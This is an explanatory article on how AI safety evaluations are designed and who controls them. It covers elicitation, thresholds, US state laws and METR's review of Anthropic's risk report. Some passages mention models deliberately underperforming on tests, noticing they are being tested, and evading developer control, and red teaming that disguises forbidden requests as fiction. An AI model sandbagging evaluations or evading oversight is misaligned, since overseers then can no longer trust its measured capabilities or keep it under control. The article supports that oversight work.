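# Regulators and government testing bodies in the design of AI safety evaluations

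## What an AI safety evaluation is and what designing one involves

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. They mainly want to learn whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, but also whether it could cause harm while acting on its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety plan under which evaluation results affect what the company may do with a model. Governments also use these evaluations, and several now employ their own testers.

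Designing an AI safety evaluation involves deciding what to test, how much effort to put into the testing, and which result would be cause for alarm. The result depends on these decisions, even though it usually comes as a number and looks like a plain measurement. Two competent teams that decide differently can test the same model for the same danger and reach opposite conclusions.

### The main kinds of evaluation

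A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key, which evaluators can use to test many models. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, gives a practical laboratory problem and four to ten statements about it, and the model must pick out all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who answered the same questions.

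Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out where its defences fail. A red teamer might dress up a forbidden request as fiction, then as homework, until the model complies. In the competitions that NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes, contestants race to devise new attacks on AI models and their defences. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; CAISI was its AI testing body, which now goes by the name CAISSI.)

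An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a simulated computer network in which the model must complete a 32-stage attack. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do the same.

A novice uplift study compares how novices perform with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. They spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without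 it.

These kinds of evaluation differ in the resources they require and in how directly they test for harm. Evaluators can repeat a benchmark on every new model, often using another AI model to mark the answers. The laboratory trial took 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. Evaluators can also measure a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can.

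### Who takes part

A developer is the company that made the model. It has access to the model first, employs many of the relevant experts, and has a financial stake in the result. A third-party evaluator is a private or non-profit organisation that tests models it did not develop. METR, an American non-profit, is one example.

A government testing body is part of the state but cannot by itself compel or forbid anything. UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities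 that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

A regulator has legal power to require information, access or changes from a developer. The EU AI Office is the main example. The power to demand an evaluation does not determine what the evaluation should contain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act leaves unclear what this means in practice.

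At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and companies made an early attempt to divide the work of safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records what the participants agreed, developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, while governments have a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. The participants also promised to work towards shared methods, but did not say who would design the external tests.

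### Designing, running and judging

Designing a test, running it and judging its result are separate jobs, and different organisations can do them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes design as starting with modelling the risk and turning it into something a test can plausibly answer. The designers then write the questions, develop a method for drawing out the AI model's abilities, and set the criteria for assessing what it does. Running the test means putting a particular model through it. Judging the result means deciding what the score implies about danger and what should follow.

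A public body could write a test, let the developer run it, and judge the results itself. In other industries, public bodies tend to do more of the running and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive. Control over the content of a test (design authority) can also be separate from control over the model access, computing power, data and money it needs (infrastructure authority).

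The separation works well enough for a list of questions that suits any model, but not for elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A prompt that works on one model can fail on another, so evaluators try something, look at what the model does, adjust and try again. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that developing such a method can require as much access to the model as running the test does. A government team that has written excellent questions but sees the model only after release has therefore designed only part of a pre-release test, and someone with earlier access has to design the rest.

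Running a test involves design choices even when the questions are already written. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran some of the tasks from five benchmarks written by other groups, with far larger computing budgets and repeated attempts. They warn that their absolute scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

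Official guidance is most detailed on how to run evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It covers the steps from choosing an existing benchmark to debugging the results, but not how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, also covers analysis and reporting, again for automated benchmarks. NIST's draft framework for helping organisations construct their own tests, which sets out four stages, came out only in August 2026, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports.

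### From a harm to a set of tasks

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model to four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks to estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform those tasks, and take some action if it succeeds, such as withholding release. Each step rests on an assumption that the evaluators may not be able to defend.

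Designing an evaluation starts with choosing a harm and the person who might cause it. "Biological risk" is too vague to test, but a team can build a study around "a novice plans the reconstruction of a dangerous virus", as the developer Reflection did for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The choice of person matters as much as the choice of harm. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. A study of novices can therefore give a reassuring result without testing people who have that training.

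The designers also need a point of comparison. Hong and colleagues compared AI users with people who had only the internet. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, another company's model, to find out how much danger its own release would add. If Kimi K3 already helps a novice a great deal, comparing against it can show almost no added risk, while comparing against the internet alone shows a lot. Both results can be correct because they measure different things, and a regulator might well want the comparison the developer did not choose.

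The next step is to choose the tasks. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every test of this kind uses substitute tasks. Barnett and Thiergart state that a poor result counts as evidence of safety only if success at the substitute is necessary for causing the harm. Otherwise, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. A laboratory test of novices, for example, would miss the risk from a model that helps a group that has a trained technician and lacks only a plan.

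Two studies from February 2026 suggest how much an evaluation's result can depend on its tasks. Hong and colleagues had volunteers work in a laboratory and found no significant benefit from AI in completing the core work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores. The studies are hard to compare directly because they differed in participants and length, and for one virology task Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left the AI less room to help. Still, the most obvious difference is the tasks, and a policymaker who had read only one of the two papers would have had the wrong impression of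 what was known.

Evaluators use the term validity for the degree to which a test measures the risk it is meant to measure. A test can lose validity if its questions were in a model's training data, which is why some designers keep questions secret as held-out data. It can also lose validity if its tasks become too easy. The longest task in UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours, and UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both 2026 models, succeeded at nearly 100% of the longest tasks. Once models succeed that often, the suite can show that they are very capable but not how capable.

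### Which version, and with which safeguards

Evaluators have to say which version of a model they tested, because models change until release and often afterwards, and the differences can be large. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from beginning to end. Testing only the earlier version would have understated the model's capabilities.

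Designers also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block harmful exchanges. Testing with these safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could obtain, while testing with them off measures what the model can do, which matters if somebody defeats the safeguards or steals the model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards in place, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses.

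Confusing how a product behaves with what the model is capable of gives misleading scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested models working alone on a long virology exercise, they counted each refusal as a zero. This is reasonable for measuring how the product behaves but wrong for estimating capability, because a model that can answer but refuses gets the same score as one that can't. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators of misuse may need more access than the public gets, including a version without safety training and permission to train it further. In practice, the developer decides whether to grant this access unless a law requires it.

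### How much elicitation

A model rarely shows its full ability in response to a single plain question. To elicit more of that ability, evaluators can ask the model to break a problem into parts, connect it to the internet or a programming tool, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, but tuning prompts on the same items used for the reported result can inflate the score. The International Network suggests that evaluators keep a few items for exploration, tune on perhaps 70 to 80% of the rest and hold back the remainder for the final result.

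The amount of computing a model may use while it works is a large part of elicitation, and evaluators count it in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. UK AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% success. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. More computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a cap that had little effect on results a year ago can now cause evaluators to substantially underestimate what a model can do.

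For misuse, at least, a team can judge whether it has tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities by comparing its efforts with what a plausible attacker could manage. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, uses this standard. Companies that sign it must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant malicious actors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers do not always make this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 50% on this point because the framework names suitable techniques without relating them to what attackers might do.

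Evaluators do not have that standard of comparison for harm that a model might cause on its own. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators would then have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability, but see no current way to justify a claim to have done so, partly because a model might underperform on purpose.

### Scores and thresholds

Scoring requires deciding how to mark each answer and how to combine the marks. A program can check whether a cyberattack task has succeeded. A written plan needs a human or AI marker and a rubric, such as the list of 14 features that Reflection looked for in its participants' laboratory protocols. The International Network advises evaluators to check AI markers against human ones on a sample. Averaging marks over attempts measures how a model typically performs, while counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds shows what a persistent user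 could get from the model.

A threshold is the result at which a developer or public body has said that action must follow. That action may be a halt, stronger safeguards or just a closer look. METR (2024) has published a protocol with example recommendations that base the level of precaution on both the score and how fast scores are rising. Earlier design choices can matter just as much as the threshold, even though the threshold looks like the real decision and is therefore the natural thing for politicians and regulators to argue over. A small invented example shows this.

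Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that solves 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. Its new model solves each task with probability 0.1 on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the evaluators allow one attempt per task, the expected score is 10%, and the model passes comfortably. If they allow ten attempts and count any success, the model fails a task only when it fails ten times in a row. The probability of that is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the expected score is

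1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%, and the developer must hold the model back. The model, the tasks and the threshold are the same in both cases. With six attempts the expected score would be 47% and with seven 52%, so the whole verdict turns on the seventh attempt.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker the designers had in mind. A hacker often sees at once whether an attack has worked and can keep trying, so even ten attempts may be too few. Someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that an attempt has failed, and may run out of materials. McFadyen and colleagues built this difference in feedback into their study. In one condition they told the model whether each submission was correct, and in the other they only acknowledged receiving it. Repeated submission raised scores on all five of their main benchmarks, and the feedback helped most on two of them.

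The result also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. A second model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest would also score 10% on one attempt, but it would still score 10% after ten. Evaluators cannot distinguish the two models from a single run, which is a good reason to run every task several times, whatever the scoring rule.

The number of tasks also limits what anyone can conclude. If a model solves 8 of 20 tasks, its score of 40% is below the 50% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so its true success rate on tasks of this kind could easily be above the threshold. If it had solved 80 of 200 tasks, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from roughly 33% to 47%, entirely below the threshold. The 20-task result can't show that the model is below the threshold or that it is above, so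 the outcome depends on whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof.

Real studies run into the same difficulty. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. Reflection states that its own small trial was not statistically significant. Failing to show a danger in trials like these does not show that there is none.

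### What to report

A reader who sees only "40%" cannot tell which of these situations applies. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record the exact model version, the company that served it, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and how they combined the scores, and to report the uncertainty in the result. It also asks them to keep full logs, where they can discover that a model found the answers online or remarked during the test that it was probably being tested. Either discovery changes what the score means. UK AISI would replace the single score with a curve that shows how performance rises with the computing budget. If performance is still rising where the test stops, the reported figure is a minimum.

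Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, and their reasons for believing them, so that outside experts can review them. Inadequate reasons would be grounds for halting development, even if the model had scored below every threshold. Developers could withhold details that would alert malicious actors to new methods, so someone would have to decide how much they disclose.

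## Evaluations designed by the developer alone

At present, the developer usually makes nearly every decision about how to test its models, including how much to disclose about its evaluations. American companies have had particular freedom in this because President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. California and New York have passed laws on the subject, but both states let the company decide what the tests contain.

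### Safety frameworks and release decisions

A safety framework is a document in which a developer names the dangers it will test for and sets a threshold for each. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other leading companies followed with their own, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. The shared idea is that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and, if a model has one, holds it back until adequate safeguards are in place.

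Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* describes how OpenAI applied this threshold to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The model answered four of the ten questions on a hard biology benchmark, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. It also avoided a mistake that earlier models tended to make on a test about acquiring pathogens. Experts judged that it could help users substantially, especially those with laboratory experience. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High anyway and switched on the safeguards.

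Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an alarm below the threshold so that the company has time to prepare. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off this alarm for cyberattacks (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). The alarm was meant to warn of a model that could cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more.

The developer also makes the final decision. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, for example, a group of its staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The company then publishes a system card, which describes the tests and results for a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 123 pages long.

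In 2026 Anthropic also began publishing risk reports. Each covers the company's models over a period, including some it has not released, and argues for a rating of each danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for what goes into these reports, what the company may redact, and how it selects outside reviewers. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a report since April 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so when the August report came out.

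### Automated research at Anthropic, from threshold to verdict

One danger Anthropic tracks is that its models will speed up AI research. If a model helps to build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and helps more, and at each step the company has less time to check that the new model is safe. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", or two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

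This is harder to test than whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

speed-up = progress per year now ÷ progress per year before AI began to help

Anthropic itself decided what counts as progress, which years make up the baseline, and how much of any increase to credit to AI rather than to more staff or bigger computers. Each choice can change the ratio. For instance, a baseline that includes a slow year makes current progress look faster.

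Anthropic's first attempt, in its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, relied on indirect evidence. The company had a set of research tasks for its models, but the models had become too good at them for the scores to be very informative. The verdict therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was low, but its own research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's original review (2026) had concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict, and Anthropic planned changes in response.

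Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the new threshold for automated research and kept the rating at "low", but said it was less confident than before because its best internal tests had stopped being informative.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the same report raised the risk rating for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months.

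The verdict on automated research thus depended on a threshold that Anthropic had written and recently changed, tests it had designed that its models had outgrown, and its own interpretation of the remaining evidence. The verdict may still be right. The tests had stopped working because the models had improved, which would have happened to a government's tests too, and METR's criticism of the February report gave Anthropic a good reason to reconsider partial automation. A reader of the August report could see that the threshold had changed, but could not independently tell whether a different threshold would have changed the verdict.

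### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send summaries to the state covering the risks from models it uses internally.

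The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The bill the legislature first passed would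 have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act does not include that ban.

Both laws address which harms a company has to consider. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers seem comfortable with this definition. Anthropic (2026), for example, recommends it in a policy proposal whose rules would apply at a tenth of SB 53's training-compute threshold.

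Both laws leave the company to decide which tasks should stand in for a biological attack, whether to test with safeguards off, and what score should stop a release. Neither sets a minimum for elicitation, whereas the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to match the efforts of a plausible attacker. A developer that allows the model one attempt per task and describes this accurately complies as fully as one that allows a hundred. SB 53 may even give companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate elicitation" than a promise of exactly 50 attempts.

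The laws make some kinds of dishonesty riskier. A company that knew its model had crossed a threshold and reported that it hadn't would be breaking the law in California. Before 2026, it would have been breaking only its own policy. But neither law lets an official who suspects that a test is too easy order a harder one.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument against leaving test design to the developer has three premises: the company gains from a favourable result, it has discretion over decisions that affect the result, and outsiders cannot check how it used that discretion. If all three are true, a favourable result is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from someone with nothing to gain.

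A company clearly gains from a favourable result, because it can release the model sooner and may avoid paying for new safeguards. When METR published its assessment in November 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever. Such a stake can influence results even when everyone acts in good faith. An engineer will probably look for a bug after an alarming score, but may not after a reassuring one. Auditors paid by the company they audit face a similar incentive, whose effect researchers have measured in other industries.

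The best reply is that the company has its own reasons to want accurate tests, because if its model helped someone kill people, it could expect lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws. Companies sometimes decide against their immediate interest. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that it had to, and Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 after testers found that it might help novices make biological weapons.

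But reputation and liability affect a company only if somebody can trace the harm back to its model, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. They also seem to work much better on some companies than on others. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any tests for dangerous capabilities, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that outsiders had no way to know whether it had run any. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without safety information in July 2025, and testers soon found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents.

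A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level, including warning tests for it, before training a model at the level below. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having published detailed warning tests for the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, which is true but less than it had promised. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, with version 3.0 taking effect on 24 February 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July.

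Developers can answer that someone has to have this discretion and they are best qualified to use it. They know how they trained the model and can test it months before anyone else. They can also change a test in an afternoon, which matters when a test that was informative in one risk report is useless by the next. If a public body had written Anthropic's research tasks into law, it would now be enforcing a test that every new model passes.

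This reply is persuasive about tasks and elicitation, where knowledge of the model helps, but much weaker about thresholds. Deciding how much danger the public should accept requires no special access to a model, and most of the people at risk are not the company's staff or shareholders. Newman and colleagues argue on these grounds that government, academia and civil society should help to set and oversee thresholds.

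Developers' best reply to the question of whether outsiders can check their evaluations is that they publish a great deal. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and nobody outside the company would have known about the eleven-month classifier gap if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, came to think them valuable for this reason, but noted that this assumes Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. Readers can also look for weak arguments in a published report, and METR found some in February.

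But published methods let outsiders check only the developer's reasoning, not the facts. Independent researchers can rerun a test on a released model if the developer publishes the questions, but it may be unwilling to publish questions about weapons. They can't rerun any test on a model that exists only inside the company. The classifier gap complicates both sides' arguments, because Anthropic was candid about it, yet for eleven months no outsider could have noticed what the company had missed.

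The force of the argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that before any test a model is equally likely to be above or below a danger threshold. A disinterested tester clears 95% of models that are truly below the threshold and mistakenly clears 10% of those above it. If this tester clears the model, the probability that it is above the threshold anyway is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. Now suppose that a developer, through many small choices, clears half of the models that are truly above the threshold. If the developer clears the model, the probability that it is above becomes

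0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

or about 34%. The two testers have announced the same result, but the developer's is far less reassuring.

The developer's warnings lose much less of their value than its all-clears do. When the disinterested tester warns of danger, the model is above the threshold with probability 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. When the developer does, the probability is 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any company, but the asymmetry holds whenever a developer is inclined to overlook danger rather than exaggerate it. A policymaker can therefore accept a company's warning with little further evidence, but should ask for more before accepting its all-clear.

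### Whose questions the tests answer

An unbiased developer could still design tests that are of little use to a government. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found signs of this for *Under the radar?* (2024) when it interviewed 16 people between January and April 2024, including people from AI companies, outside evaluators, academia and civil society. The institute concluded that evaluations served companies' needs better than those of the public or regulators. Commercial incentives led the large companies to concentrate on model performance and on failures that could embarrass them, at the expense of problems that might matter more to society.

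Interviewees also wanted regulators to say what they needed from evaluations, which puts some of the responsibility on governments. A company cannot design a test to inform a public decision if nobody has told it what the decision is, and in early 2024 hardly anyone had. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views were, and the institute conducted them before the California and New York laws existed and before any company had published a risk report. Companies now test for much more than the risk of embarrassment. Still, the state laws require companies to explain their own tests but do not specify what the state wants to know.

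Developers and governments can need different information about the pace of AI research. Anthropic designed its threshold to determine when its own additional safeguards should be in place, so a yes or no is enough. A government deciding how quickly to pass a law would want to know the rate itself, how uncertain it is and whether it is still rising. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, has acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of this rate, because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

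### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 2026 investigation comes closest to directly checking how a developer used its discretion. Anthropic invited METR to examine its claim that it had not yet reached the threshold for automated research. METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published a review of the relevant part of the August risk report and a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

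METR could see far more than an ordinary outsider. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reproduces METR's summary of the material, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, records of how much code employees and AI agents produced, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was therefore checking the company's measurements rather than making its own.

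The public and private versions of the report described the speed-up from AI differently. In public, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic had called it significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

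The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at 2, and a reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR therefore faulted how Anthropic presented a close call, and nobody has shown that the company meant to mislead. The presentation is still the kind of favourable choice that the conflict-of-interest argument predicts, and nobody could have detected it from the public version alone.

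METR itself estimated that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff did not all agree. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Statistics alone could not settle which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, so whoever wrote the summary had considerable discretion over what to conclude.

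METR attributed roughly 80% of the October speed-up to AI, but this estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. METR was right to give these polls little weight, since a researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for it to run.

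The public can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data METR had seen and its analysis of what might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

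McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This safety argument is serious, and it would apply to some of the material even if Anthropic had no competitors to fear. But the safety and commercial reasons both support removing the same pages, so an outsider can't tell which one led to the redactions. Thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let public officials read it without giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

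Anthropic also set the terms of METR's access, which have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave another part of the August report a lighter review. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the joint report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR had not designed the exercise to hold them robustly to account.

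Defenders of the present arrangement can cite the investigation in its favor. Anthropic voluntarily opened its records, let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, and agreed with much of it. No law required any of this, and a company with more to hide could have declined. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August verdict was wrong.

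## Tests that public bodies and others design together

METR could criticise Anthropic's threshold and tests only after the company had chosen them. A public body that gets involved earlier can influence those choices without building a whole test. It can comment on a developer's plan, fund someone else's test, set a question for others to answer, or write the test with a contractor or developer. At least on paper, each option gives it a larger share of the decisions than the one before.

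### From comments to joint authorship

Commenting on a test plan leaves the developer with the most control over the design. A company might tell a government testing body that it will give its new model one attempt at each of 50 cyberattack tasks. Officials can object that real attackers keep trying, but the company can ignore the objection. Comments are most useful before the test has run, because afterwards everyone knows which scoring rule would let the model pass. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring developers to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance, so that public bodies can see which tests companies are working on and which they are neglecting. Registration would also reveal whether a company had changed its plan after seeing the results.

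A public body can address every developer at once by publishing guidelines on which risks and abilities to test. Thurnherr and colleagues expect companies to take such guidelines more seriously if they might later become compulsory, but warn that guidelines that are worded too confidently could discourage evaluators from trying other approaches.

A public body that awards a grant chooses the topic and the recipient, but it may have no say in the test's design. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the computing but had no authority over the design, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Hewlett is a private foundation, but a government could fund a test on the same terms and learn how it works only on publication.

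A public body has more influence when it sets the question a test must answer. A government deciding whether to restrict a model might ask whether the model would enable an untrained criminal to break into a hospital's network. That question rules out many irrelevant tests, but the test's builder still chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring, any of which can reverse the result.

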